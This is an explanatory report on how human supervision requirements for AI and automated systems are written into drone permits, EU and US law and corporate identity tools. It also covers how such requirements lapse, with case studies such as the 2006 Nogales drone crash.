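# Human supervision requirements on deployed AI systems and how they can be enforced

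## What does a human supervision requirement demand?

A human supervision requirement is a binding condition on the use of an AI system that obliges someone to approve what the system does, or to watch it while it runs and be able to stop it. Such conditions appear in statutes, regulatory permits, military directives and company contracts. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The supervisor is whoever is approving or watching at a given moment. That person changes with shifts, holidays and resignations, which causes much of the difficulty in enforcing the requirement.

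Drone permits make a good first case because they are public and short. A small-drone pilot in the United States must normally keep the aircraft in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator, can waive that rule for an operator with adequate safeguards. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for New Jersey Transit, a public transport operator, lets drones fly out of the pilot's sight from July 2026 to the end of July 2028. The drones follow preprogrammed routes by themselves while a remote pilot monitors them from a ground station. This automation is modest compared with a current AI agent, but a permit for a more capable system could have the same structure, allowing the machine to run on the condition that certain people do certain things.

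The certificate lists one individual as the "Responsible Person", who answers to the FAA for the safe conduct of the flights. The certificate is nontransferable. If that individual moves to another job but the drones, pilots and software stay the same, may the drones still fly out of sight?

None of the certificate's thirty special provisions covers the case. In May 2019, the FAA answered a trade journalist's general question on the point by saying that once the listed person no longer oversees the flights, the waiver is "ineffective" and the operator falls back on the ordinary rules. So the drones may fly on Monday, but only where the pilot can see them. This answer is the agency's stated position and probably no more than that, although sUAS News' *The “Ineffective” BVLOS PrecisionHawk Waiver Story* (2020) treats it as a legal ruling. According to an earlier article from the same outlet,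 reposted as Airscope's *Asleep At The Bait And Switch*, the journalist wrote to the FAA's chief counsel but got his reply from the communications office.

The person responsible for PrecisionHawk's waiver left in September 2018. sUAS News reports that the waiver was then ineffective until July 2019, but the company kept flying. It also reports that an official judged the flights safe based on a short phone call, without seeing any flight logs. This account comes from one hostile writer, but a drone can keep flying after its permission lapses without anyone acting in bad faith.

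### What the system does if the human does nothing

People usually describe supervision in terms of loops, a vocabulary long used in the debate about autonomous weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of "human-on-the-loop" weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator "who can override the robots' actions". Outside that debate, people now use the same vocabulary for very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "human in the loop" now covers both a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

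Asking what the system may do when the human does nothing clears up most of the confusion. Suppose a crane blocks the planned path of a drone inspecting a railway, and the software computes a detour. With a human in the loop, the drone hovers until the pilot approves the detour. With a human on the loop, the drone takes the detour without waiting for approval, while the pilot watches and can countermand it.

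Continuous supervision requires someone to watch for as long as the drone operates, and it can accompany either arrangement. A pilot who leaves the console for ten minutes is in breach even if no crane appears. The New Jersey certificate, for example, requires the pilot or an electronic observer to watch the collision-avoidance system during all operations. Under a requirement for approval alone, the pilot's absence is not a breach until a decision comes up.

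Baum and Laux define a person's role by what happens if that person does nothing. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output unless someone outside it intervenes, and the person could prevent, change or override that output. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. An older scale of automation levels, widely used in engineering, does not single out this difference. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. A human who does not respond therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6, even though the two levels are only one step apart on the scale.

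On this account, a mandatory signature is a gate even if signing has become routine. Watching is harder to define. A supervisor who follows the drone closely and rightly leaves it alone has made no causal difference to that flight, though she would have stopped a bad one. When no intervention is needed, the flight path is the same whether a supervisor was watching attentively or no one was there, so an inspector who has only the system's outputs cannot tell whether the flight was supervised.

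The timing of supervision also matters. Baum and Laux allow that someone on the loop may watch live, review logs afterwards, or set limits in advance and revise them. Only live watching can change the decision at hand. They count reviewing a batch before its release as live watching with a delay, because the reviewer can still act before anything takes effect. Reading last week's logs may teach a deployer a great deal, but it does not meet a condition that someone be able to stop the system.

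A person's role can also differ between decisions made by the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. An order to "keep a human in the loop" of that car is incomplete unless the drafter specifies which decision it covers. Some drafters require more than one kind of supervision. A California Assembly analysis of SB 833, a state bill on critical infrastructure, describes a duty to have a human monitor the AI system in real time and also review and approve its plans or actions.

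The value of an approval step depends on what the person approving can contribute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a route planner. The planner may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. It may instead offer several routes to choose from, or involve the driver in decisions ranging from the destination to the number of stops. The paper classes the accept-or-reject case as human on the loop, since the driver can only halt the system. Baum and Laux would put the driver in the loop if the car cannot set off without acceptance. Baum and Laux's distinction seems better for enforcement, because an inspector can withhold approval and see whether the system acts anyway, whereas Chiodo and colleagues concede that sorting real systems into their classes takes deep analysis of the computation.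 However, a system can pass the inspector's test and still leave its supervisor with almost nothing to decide, so Chiodo and colleagues' concern about what the supervisor contributes still applies.

### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies often promise "human oversight" rather than "human control". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that these are different activities, and they use "supervision" to cover both. Control is operational and takes place before or while the system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to find failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them next time. For the railway drone, a programmed boundary it cannot cross and the pilot's veto are both forms of control, while a monthly review of flight logs is oversight.

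The distinction is useful mainly because an organisation can have plenty of oversight and no control. Its auditors may document every bad detour even though nobody could have stopped one. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control behind it, since noticing a failure in time doesn't help someone who can't act. They also argue that live human supervision is sometimes impossible. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers rely on limits set beforehand.

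The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood place oversight after the event, but they also recognise an "active oversight" in which a person monitors in real time and intervenes. The classification also depends on where one draws the edge of the system. They describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, which can be classified as a machine with a person overseeing it or as a single system with a human in the loop. They leave the choice to management, provided that management documents it.

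Other writers use "oversight" to mean nearly the opposite. Baum and Laux, writing with the EU AI Act in mind, reserve "human oversight" for a person who is prepared and positioned to intervene in a running process, which is close to what Manheim and Homewood call control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to three layers: people who halt or override single outputs, people who retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. A contract that requires only "human oversight" could therefore oblige the deployer to keep someone ready to stop the system or to hold a quarterly audit, so a drafter who wants the former has to specify it.

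### Being at the post and being able to act

A presence rule requires a deployer to have a qualified person at the post. A capability rule requires that this person be able to understand, override and stop the system. Presence rules are attractive because a roster or a door log is nearly enough to prove compliance. Their weakness is that they allow nominal review, which is approval without real examination or without the power to decide otherwise. Baum and Laux do not consider someone who clicks "approve" on every case to be an overseer, even though that person is in the loop.

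According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer is capable of intervening only if she understands enough to recognise when to act and has enough causal influence to carry the action out. They add that organisations must assign people to the role and train them for it. Chiodo and colleagues cite a longer list from Sterz and co-authors, on which an effective overseer also needs the self-control to act on her own judgement and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight, neither of which a door log records.

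Manheim and Homewood suggest, for want of better ones, a rough measure of supervision that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Coverage is the share of the operation that somebody watches, detection is the share of failures that the watcher notices, and remediation is the share of those that the watcher corrects. In an invented example, if a pilot sits at the console for the whole flight, notices half of the faults and corrects four in five of those, the product is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Six faults in ten get through, but the deployer has fully complied with a rule requiring the pilot's presence, because that rule applies only to coverage.

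Capability rules, by contrast, require the right thing, but compliance with them is hard to show. Baum and Laux admit that there is no ground truth for "safe enough" on which to base a threshold.

Drone waivers divide the two demands, capability and accountability, between different people. The remote pilot must be capable of supervising the flight, which takes documented training, a demonstration of skill, and a ground station that shows position, battery condition and signal strength in real time. The responsible person is accountable for the operations and should have ongoing knowledge of them, but needs no remote pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *Part 107 Operational Waiver Application Instructions*. On the newer application form, applicants give a telephone number at which this person can be reached during operations, a much weaker requirement than watching them, according to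 the FAA's *Request and Manage a Part 107 Operational Waiver*. A planned FAA rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight has a similar division. Holders of the certificate for higher-risk flights would designate an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator, neither of whom would need a pilot certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The final version went to government review on 10 July 2026, and the FAA's deadline for issuing it is 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

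The responsible person's departure doesn't make the next flight less safe, because the same people are still watching the drone, but it probably makes flights in the following months less safe. The responsible person has to make sure that new pilots know the terms, that the list of aircraft is current and that somebody keeps up the maintenance. Without a responsible person, the pilots' capability can decay and nobody is obliged to notice.

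### Five tests of enforceability

A requirement can ask for the right kind of supervision and still have no force. Whether anybody can enforce it comes down to five tests:

1. The breach has a definition, clear enough for a stranger with the records to say of any given hour whether the deployer was in compliance.
2. Someone other than the supervisor can detect the breach.
3. An identifiable person or organisation answers for it.
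4. A consequence follows, such as a fine, a halt or the loss of the permit.
5. The system has a specified behaviour for any time when it has no supervisor.

The New Jersey waiver defines a violation clearly. Any failure to comply with any provision is a violation, and several provisions are exact. For instance, if the operator uses visual observers, there must be enough of them to watch at least two miles of airspace around the drone. The FAA has kept discretion over the consequences, since it may cancel the waiver at any time and may stop or delay flights.

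Detection is weaker because it depends heavily on someone asking for records. The operator must keep training records, maintenance logs and lists of pilots and aircraft, and must produce them on request. If the PrecisionHawk account is accurate, ten months can pass before anyone asks.

It can become unclear who is answerable when the responsible party leaves. The certificate is issued to New Jersey Transit and makes its "holder" responsible for strict observance, but under the FAA application instructions the official holder is the responsible party, who may be a company's representative. If that representative resigns, the company may be left with a certificate whose holder works elsewhere.

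Documentation alone will not close such gaps. Manheim and Homewood propose a form on which developers would record, for each method of supervision, the risks it addresses, how the human is involved, the conditions under which it works, how it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. A deployer who filled it in honestly would do much to define what counts as a breach, but the form has no field for who is accountable for a failure or what happens to them.

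How a system should behave without a supervisor is easy to overlook, because it is an engineering question and the rest of the requirement is about people. The usual answer is a safe state, such as stopped or parked, that the system can enter by itself and in which it does no harm unattended. Finding one can be difficult. A hovering drone has limited battery, so it can wait for approval only temporarily. A safe state may also depend on a person. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and awaits instructions when something goes wrong. This works if somebody is there to notice, but stops working once the operator uses the car for deliveries with nobody inside.

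The New Jersey certificate partly addresses this. If the radio link fails, the drone must follow a predetermined route to regain it. If that doesn't work, the drone must carry out the loss-of-control procedure in the waiver application. If anyone breaks a provision, the people running the flight, not the drone, must stop operations as soon as they safely can. A pilot who walks away while the link is working breaks the certificate's terms but doesn't trigger the lost-link procedure, so the drone can keep following its waypoints.

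## How do laws write the requirement?

The railway drone is a convenient way to see what a complete supervision requirement contains. A drafter who wanted to leave nothing open could write a clause like this invented one:

> While a drone is in flight, the operator shall keep a certified pilot at the console. The pilot shall watch no more than four drones and be able to land any of them. The pilot shall sign the log when starting and ending a watch, and shall not leave until another certified pilot has signed on. The duty ends when the last drone has landed.

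The clause has eight elements: who owes the duty (the operator), who may supervise (a certified pilot), when (throughout each flight), over how many systems (four), with what powers (landing the drone), with what record (the signed log), how the watch passes from one supervisor to the next (relief), and when the duty ends. Leaving out any element gives the operator some room to weaken supervision. Without the number, one pilot could supervise forty drones. Without the rule on relief, the day pilot could leave at five and the night pilot could arrive at twenty past, leaving the drones unsupervised for twenty minutes.

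### The AI Act splits the duty in two

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and sorting emergency calls. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign people to do so.

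A deployer can have both duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that an organisation may take on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post from Data Protection Report, gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. An employer who builds such an agent from a general-purpose model would have to design the stop button and also assign someone to use it.

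The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the design duty in its July 2026 wording. The provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against contrary evidence;
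- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This is a good list of what a capable supervisor needs, but it only describes what the provider supplies. Article 14 requires a system that somebody could oversee at any time, which is weaker than requiring constant oversight. The provider is not in breach if the supervisor has a clear display and a working stop button but never looks at either.

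One paragraph of Article 14 is much stricter. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An inspector can check whether any single match met this approval rule. However, EU or national law can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where requiring two verifiers is disproportionate under that law. Police and border forces are probably the main users of such systems.

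Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page, which predates the July 2026 amendment, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, have the same wording for this duty. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system based on them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules of financial services law.

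The deployer must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. Article 12, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events over their lifetime. It specifies that logs must show when each use began and ended and who verified the results only for remote biometric identification. Six months of logs from a CV-ranking tool could therefore contain every ranking without showing who was supervising.

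### Relief, ratios and vacancies

An emergency call centre might use an AI system to rank incoming calls by urgency around the clock, with only one supervisor on the night shift. If she goes home ill, Article 26 does not require her to wait for a colleague or tell him which calls seemed wrongly ranked. It does not limit how many calls one person may supervise, so the supervisor at a neighbouring centre may take on hers along with his own. It also sets no deadline for replacing her and does not specify what the system must do until then.

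The centre arguably breaches the duty to assign oversight as soon as nobody competent is on shift, but it could answer that it assigned her in writing in January. The duty to suspend use applies only when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk, and the absence of an overseer may or may not count as one. The stop button required by Article 14 doesn't help unless somebody presses it.

Even a ratio of systems to supervisors would need careful drafting, because it is unclear what counts as one system. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked AI agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as a single system for classification. If a law counted systems the same way, a limit of four systems per supervisor could still leave one person supervising four hundred programs.

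These gaps exist because the same two articles govern a CV ranker and an emergency line, and no single ratio or shift pattern suits both. Article 14 therefore requires measures commensurate with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the measures that the provider indicates. The provider could put the detail in the instructions for use, for example that one supervisor may watch at most three lines, and that the system must return to first-come order when no one has signed on. A deployer who ignored those terms would breach Article 26. But the deployer pays the supervisors' wages, so a provider who wants to make the sale has little reason to volunteer terms that raise the wage bill.

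### None of this applies yet

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Legislators said they delayed the requirements because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

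The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service at the new date, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer using a hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 would apparently never have to assign anyone to oversee it under Article 26, unless someone significantly redesigned the tool. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

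The amendment also softened a general duty that affects who may supervise. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who deal with AI systems understand them sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained, but it covers only high-risk systems and does not apply until the new dates.

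New guidelines may close some of the gaps before then. Under the amended Act, the European Commission is to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, among other provisions. The Commission has said that guidance on complying with the high-risk duties will follow its guidance on classification. The guidelines could suggest ratios or handover procedures for particular uses, but they would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

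### What adding a human does to the other rules

A deployer may try to avoid a costly rule on automated systems by putting a person somewhere in the process. Three laws each address this differently.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so oversight can hardly be a way out of the category. Software that ranks job applicants for an employer remains high-risk even if a recruiter confirms every ranking, whether or not the recruiter has the power to change it.

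The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improve work that a human has already completed, or detect patterns in earlier human decisions and do not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt. A provider may use the type and degree of human involvement as evidence that the system's task is limited enough to qualify, but cannot obtain the exemption just by adding a requirement for human involvement. Data Protection Report notes that the draft would exempt a CV parser, which extracts the contents of an application, but not a tool that scores the applicant's answers.

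This approach is hard on deployers with excellent reviewers, because their systems get the same classification as systems that nobody checks. Basing an exemption on the quality of review would be worse, because that quality is difficult to prove and easy to overstate.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a loan officer takes a real part in refusing a loan, the right does not apply. The article does not specify what the officer has to do, so courts and regulators have had to decide. The wording alone therefore gives lenders a reason to add a human approval step but does not require them to make it a good one.

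Article 22 also permits fully automated decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the controller (the organisation that decides how and why personal data is used) must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This safeguard does not require a lender to have anyone supervise the system as it refuses loans, or to review a refusal unless the applicant asks.

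California's privacy regulator has a similar rule, but it defines the human's role. The rule covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or employment, must give notice and, with exceptions, a way to opt out, among other duties. Technology falls outside the definition if there is human involvement, which requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

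The second condition is the most valuable of the three because it concerns what the reviewer does. A well-trained manager with full authority who clicks "approve" on every case meets the first and third conditions but fails the second. The rule sets no limit on caseload, but this condition implies one. A reviewer who handles 480 job applications in an eight-hour day has one minute for each and could not easily claim to have analysed the output and the rest of the file.

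A business that fails California's test can keep using the system, but the system counts as covered technology, so the business owed people the notice and the opt-out from the start. A business can choose to provide those instead of paying for careful reviewers, which makes the rule closer to a choice between two duties than to a supervision requirement.

### Oversight of platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, which use software to assign jobs, monitor workers and close accounts. Member states must turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, so a platform's precise duties will depend on how each country writes its law.

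Article 10 of the directive combines two kinds of supervision. The first happens mostly after a decision has been made. Platforms must oversee the effects of individual decisions that automated systems take or support, and must evaluate those effects at least every two years with the involvement of workers' representatives. If the software wrongly sends a courier fewer jobs in January, it may be a long time before anyone notices the error in an evaluation. The second is an approval rule for the most serious decisions. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm.

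The directive covers two matters that the AI Act omits. It requires platforms to have "sufficient" people for effective oversight, the closest any of these texts comes to a general staffing ratio. The term is vague, but it would at least let an inspector ask how one employee could oversee the decisions affecting ten thousand couriers. The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. This protection probably does more for an overseer's actual power than another hour of training would, because she may have formal authority to override a system that saves her employer money and still fear the consequences of overriding it.

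The rule on account closures is weaker. That paragraph sets no qualifications for the person who closes the account, and the article does not describe how that person should reach the decision. A platform could have software recommend closures and an employee confirm them, and the review could easily become nominal. The next article lets the worker ask for an explanation and a review, but only after losing the account.

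### Approval before code goes in

The US Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense's) Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), governs the department's software and took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires the military departments and agencies to review AI-generated code according to risk. At a minimum, a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.

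Suppose an AI coding tool rewrites the part of a drone's software that decides when to return to base. Somebody has to examine and approve the change. If the only available reviewer leaves early on Friday, the change waits until Monday and the drones keep flying on the old code. Unlike the call centre requirement, this one therefore works without a rule on who takes over when the reviewer leaves. But it depends on the software pipeline blocking unapproved changes, and the instruction's section on AI does not specify that it must.

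The instruction is less demanding about the reviewer. It says "human" without any qualifier, and its section on AI does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the developer who prompted the tool. Appropriate members of development teams must receive training, including on common weaknesses in AI-generated code, but the instruction does not require reviewers to have this training before they approve a change. Nor does it limit how many changes one person may approve in a day. The lack of a limit matters because the instruction encourages AI-assisted development for its speed and includes "Automate to the Greatest Extent Possible" among its tenets.

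Other provisions partly compensate. Developers and their teams remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI, and the department treats such code as unverified input. All of it, critical or not, must go through review and security testing of the same or similar rigour as handwritten code. Projects must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The AI provisions do not require a record of who approved a change, so an investigator could learn which model wrote a faulty line but still need another source to find out who approved it.

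The instruction does not cover research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A military department or agency can also request an exception through an online portal, so the strictness of the approval rule depends on the officials who grant exceptions.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the five texts on the eight elements. "None" means that the named provision has no rule on that element, though another law may.

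| Element | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | California rule | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Instruction 8430.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Provider for design, deployer for staffing | Controller | Business making significant decisions | Platform, through national law | Military departments and agencies |
| Who may supervise | Competent, trained and authorised people | Any human | Someone able to interpret the output | Competent, trained and authorised people | Any human |
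| When | During use, with detail left to the instructions | Before the decision, or on request afterwards | Before the decision | At least every two years; before an account closure | Before approval of a critical change |
| Over how many systems | None, except two verifiers per biometric match | None | None | "Sufficient" staff | None |
| Powers | Override, reverse, stop | "Intervention", undefined | Make or change the decision | Override; decide on closures | Approve or refuse |
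| Record | System logs for at least six months | None | None in the definition | Results of the evaluation | Models, versions, datasets |
| Relief | None | None | None | None | None |
| When the duty ends | When use ends | With the decision or the review | With the decision | None | With the approval |
| Type | Capability | Presence | Capability, plus actual review | Capability; presence for closures | Presence |

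The empty row for relief matters most for the AI Act, because it is the main text here covering systems that run while a person watches.

The last row classifies the wording. GDPR Article 22 and the military instruction are presence rules, since they require a human to take part but demand no particular understanding. Article 26 of the AI Act is a capability rule, but deployers can easily treat it as a presence rule when they have to prove compliance. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), criticises teams for pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that it is enough. A chart shows that the deployer has given somebody the job, but not that this person understands the system or was present at the time in question.

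## How does a supervision requirement lapse?

A lapse is a period in which an AI system operates but the supervision requirement is unmet or no longer applies. A supervisor can remain on the organisational chart long after anyone has stopped watching. Many lapses break no rule. If the night pilot of the railway drones oversleeps, the operator is in breach. But if the permit let the operator drop the night pilot after six months, or the company rewrote the safety manual that required one, the drones fly unwatched without any violation for an inspector to find.

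There are six main routes to a lapse:

1. Relief fails, because one supervisor stops watching before the next has properly taken over.
2. An assignment ends and nobody fills the post.
3. The requirement names a person, project or permit, and expires with it.
4. A planned phase-out reduces human review in stages.
5. The number of systems per supervisor grows until the watching means little.
6. Somebody revises the policy to which the requirement refers.

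Real cases tend to combine these. The best-documented one involves a bungled transfer of control and a supervisor who was in the wrong building.

### The Nogales crash

At about 3:50 on the morning of 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Predator B drone crashed in the Arizona desert near Nogales. It came down within 100 yards of a house and injured nobody, according to the synopsis in *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The rest of this account comes from the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007).

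General Atomics, the manufacturer, flew and maintained the drone under contract. Its pilot that night had 519 hours on the older Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. He had skipped five training events, two of them on handing over control, and the Air Force representative who normally vetted such pilots had not approved him. General Atomics asked CBP to let him fly anyway. A CBP employee who was still training for the approving role agreed, on the strict condition that an instructor pilot be physically present in the control station to supervise him. The employee did not put the approval or the condition in writing.

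The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from one, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other. Each console had a lever that controlled the fuel valve when the console was flying the drone and the camera's iris when it was running the camera. The forward position opened the fuel valve, and the middle position closed it. Crews usually left the camera console's lever in the middle, so anyone who moved control of the aircraft to that console had to push the lever forward first, or the engine would stop. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers and called for a pilot in each seat. The Predator A had no such lever, and the NTSB found no specific training on the switch in the pilot's records.

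The pilot took over from a colleague at 3:00 and later described the handover briefing as normal. Soon afterwards, his console froze. The border agent gave up his seat and left. CBP's procedures called for the avionics technician to act as co-pilot during the checklist, but the technician did not do so. At some point the pilot called the instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp, on a mobile phone. The pilot was in a hurry, skipped the checklist and switched consoles with the lever in the middle position. The recorded data show the switch at 3:32:57 and the engine-out warning four seconds later. Every warning had the same tone, and the technician thought this one meant they had lost the satellite link.

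The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the data link so that the drone would enter its lost-link procedure, in which it automatically climbs to 15,000 feet and flies a set course. This was supposed to be the safe state, but it needed a running engine. The drone had also switched off its satellite system to save battery power, and the engine could not restart automatically without it. The instructor came in shortly after the link went down and said that the controls were in the wrong position. By then the drone had sunk too low for the ground station to reach it.

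The NTSB found that the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the lack of an instructor in the control station. The other factors it listed were repeated console failures, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and CBP's inadequate surveillance of the programme.

The instructor diagnosed the problem quickly, which is fairly good evidence that his presence would have helped, although he might not have stopped a hurried man from switching. The NTSB then recommended that CBP require a backup pilot, or someone equally able to keep the flight safe, to be "readily available" during operations. An instructor across the ramp with a phone could arguably meet that wording, so it is weaker than the spoken condition CBP had already failed to enforce.

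### Short gaps and long vacancies

Failed handovers between supervisors attract attention because they come at bad moments, but they probably account for few unsupervised hours. A hypothetical post staffed around the clock, with three handovers a day, has 1,095 handovers a year. If 1% of them fail and each failure leaves the system unwatched for 30 minutes, the system goes unwatched for about 5.5 hours that year. If one supervisor's assignment ends and the post stays empty for three weeks while the system keeps running, it goes unwatched for 504 hours.

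An hour after a failed relief may well be more dangerous than an hour when the post is vacant, since the incoming supervisor may not know what is wrong. But it would have to be about 92 times as dangerous for failed reliefs to matter as much as vacancies. Ships and reactors have detailed rules for relief, but an organisation that copied them without adding rules for vacancies would address only the smaller problem.

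The comparison assumes that nobody covers the empty post. Posts can empty even when the vacancies are easy to see on a roster, as happened in the US military's civilian-harm programme. Its staff help commanders avoid killing civilians and respond when they do. It is not an AI programme, but it is a human check on dangerous operations, and federal law requires the Defense Department to have a civilian-casualty policy and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

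The DoD Inspector General (2026) reviewed the programme in a report dated 13 May 2026. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives in its 2022 action plan. That month, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply cutting the centre. The Defense Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but staff had already left or moved to other work, the centre had lost many of its people and leaders, and the Army had stopped paying for the data system meant to record civilian harm. The steering committee had met seven times by December 2024 but, as of September 2025, had not met again.

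One command official told the inspectors that his command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. Another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly. Each choice is understandable for a manager with a budget, but together they emptied the posts before anyone with the authority to abolish them had done so, so nobody had to defend the decision.

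The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which is weaker than finding a violation. The Joint Staff wanted the report to say that the department's components were still meeting their statutory requirements, but the inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no additional evidence. The Under Secretary for Policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. A Pentagon spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to meeting its legal requirements. In August, Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that the program might be partially restored.

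Counting the remaining staff would also overstate how much checking goes on. Wes Bryant, the centre's chief of civilian harm assessments until 2025, said in July 2026 that they still try to do good work, but that most of it is "being thrown into the wind" (The Intercept, 2026). Bryant is a critic of the cuts and no longer works there. If he is right, those posts would count as filled under a presence rule even though most of the work is wasted.

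### When the name or the date runs out

A supervision requirement tied to a particular person, project or permit lapses when the person leaves or the project or permit ends. The effect depends on whether the permission to operate the system also ends.

When most permits expire, the permission ends along with its conditions, including any supervision requirement. In 2006, for example, the FAA approved drone flights in civil airspace through certificates that lasted a year, FlightGlobal reported. An operator whose certificate ran out lost the right to fly. In the FAA's view, the PrecisionHawk waiver worked the same way. If the company kept flying after the waiver expired, it would be breaking the rule, and it could not claim that the expiry allowed it to fly without supervision.

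The opposite arrangement, in which an activity can continue without its safeguard, is more dangerous. The Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm requires the department to carry it out through the phases of the 2022 action plan. The last phase ended with the 2025 fiscal year, with none of the plan's eleven objectives fully met. The instruction remained in force but no longer had a schedule for carrying it out. Military operations continued because they were not conditional on the plan.

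Supervision of a software agent can also lapse when an employee leaves. Suppose someone in the accounts department sets up an agent that pays invoices, then resigns. The agent has its own login and permissions, so it may keep paying invoices even after the employee's account is disabled.

Microsoft's answer is to require at least one sponsor for each agent identity in Entra, its system for managing logins. Microsoft defines a sponsor as a business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions such as whether to keep it. A separate owner handles the technical administration. Like the responsible person on a drone waiver, a sponsor doesn't have to watch the agent at work. A sponsor can still disable the agent, but cannot switch it back on, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

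Microsoft's pages differ on what happens when the sponsor leaves. Its guide for administrators describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager and lists only the notification emails as tasks to set up. Its guide to sponsor tasks, however, lists the transfer itself as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for departing staff. Simform, a software vendor, treats the second description as accurate and adds that the transfer works only if the departing employee's record names a manager. A deployer who relies on the transfer should probably test it with a dummy account.

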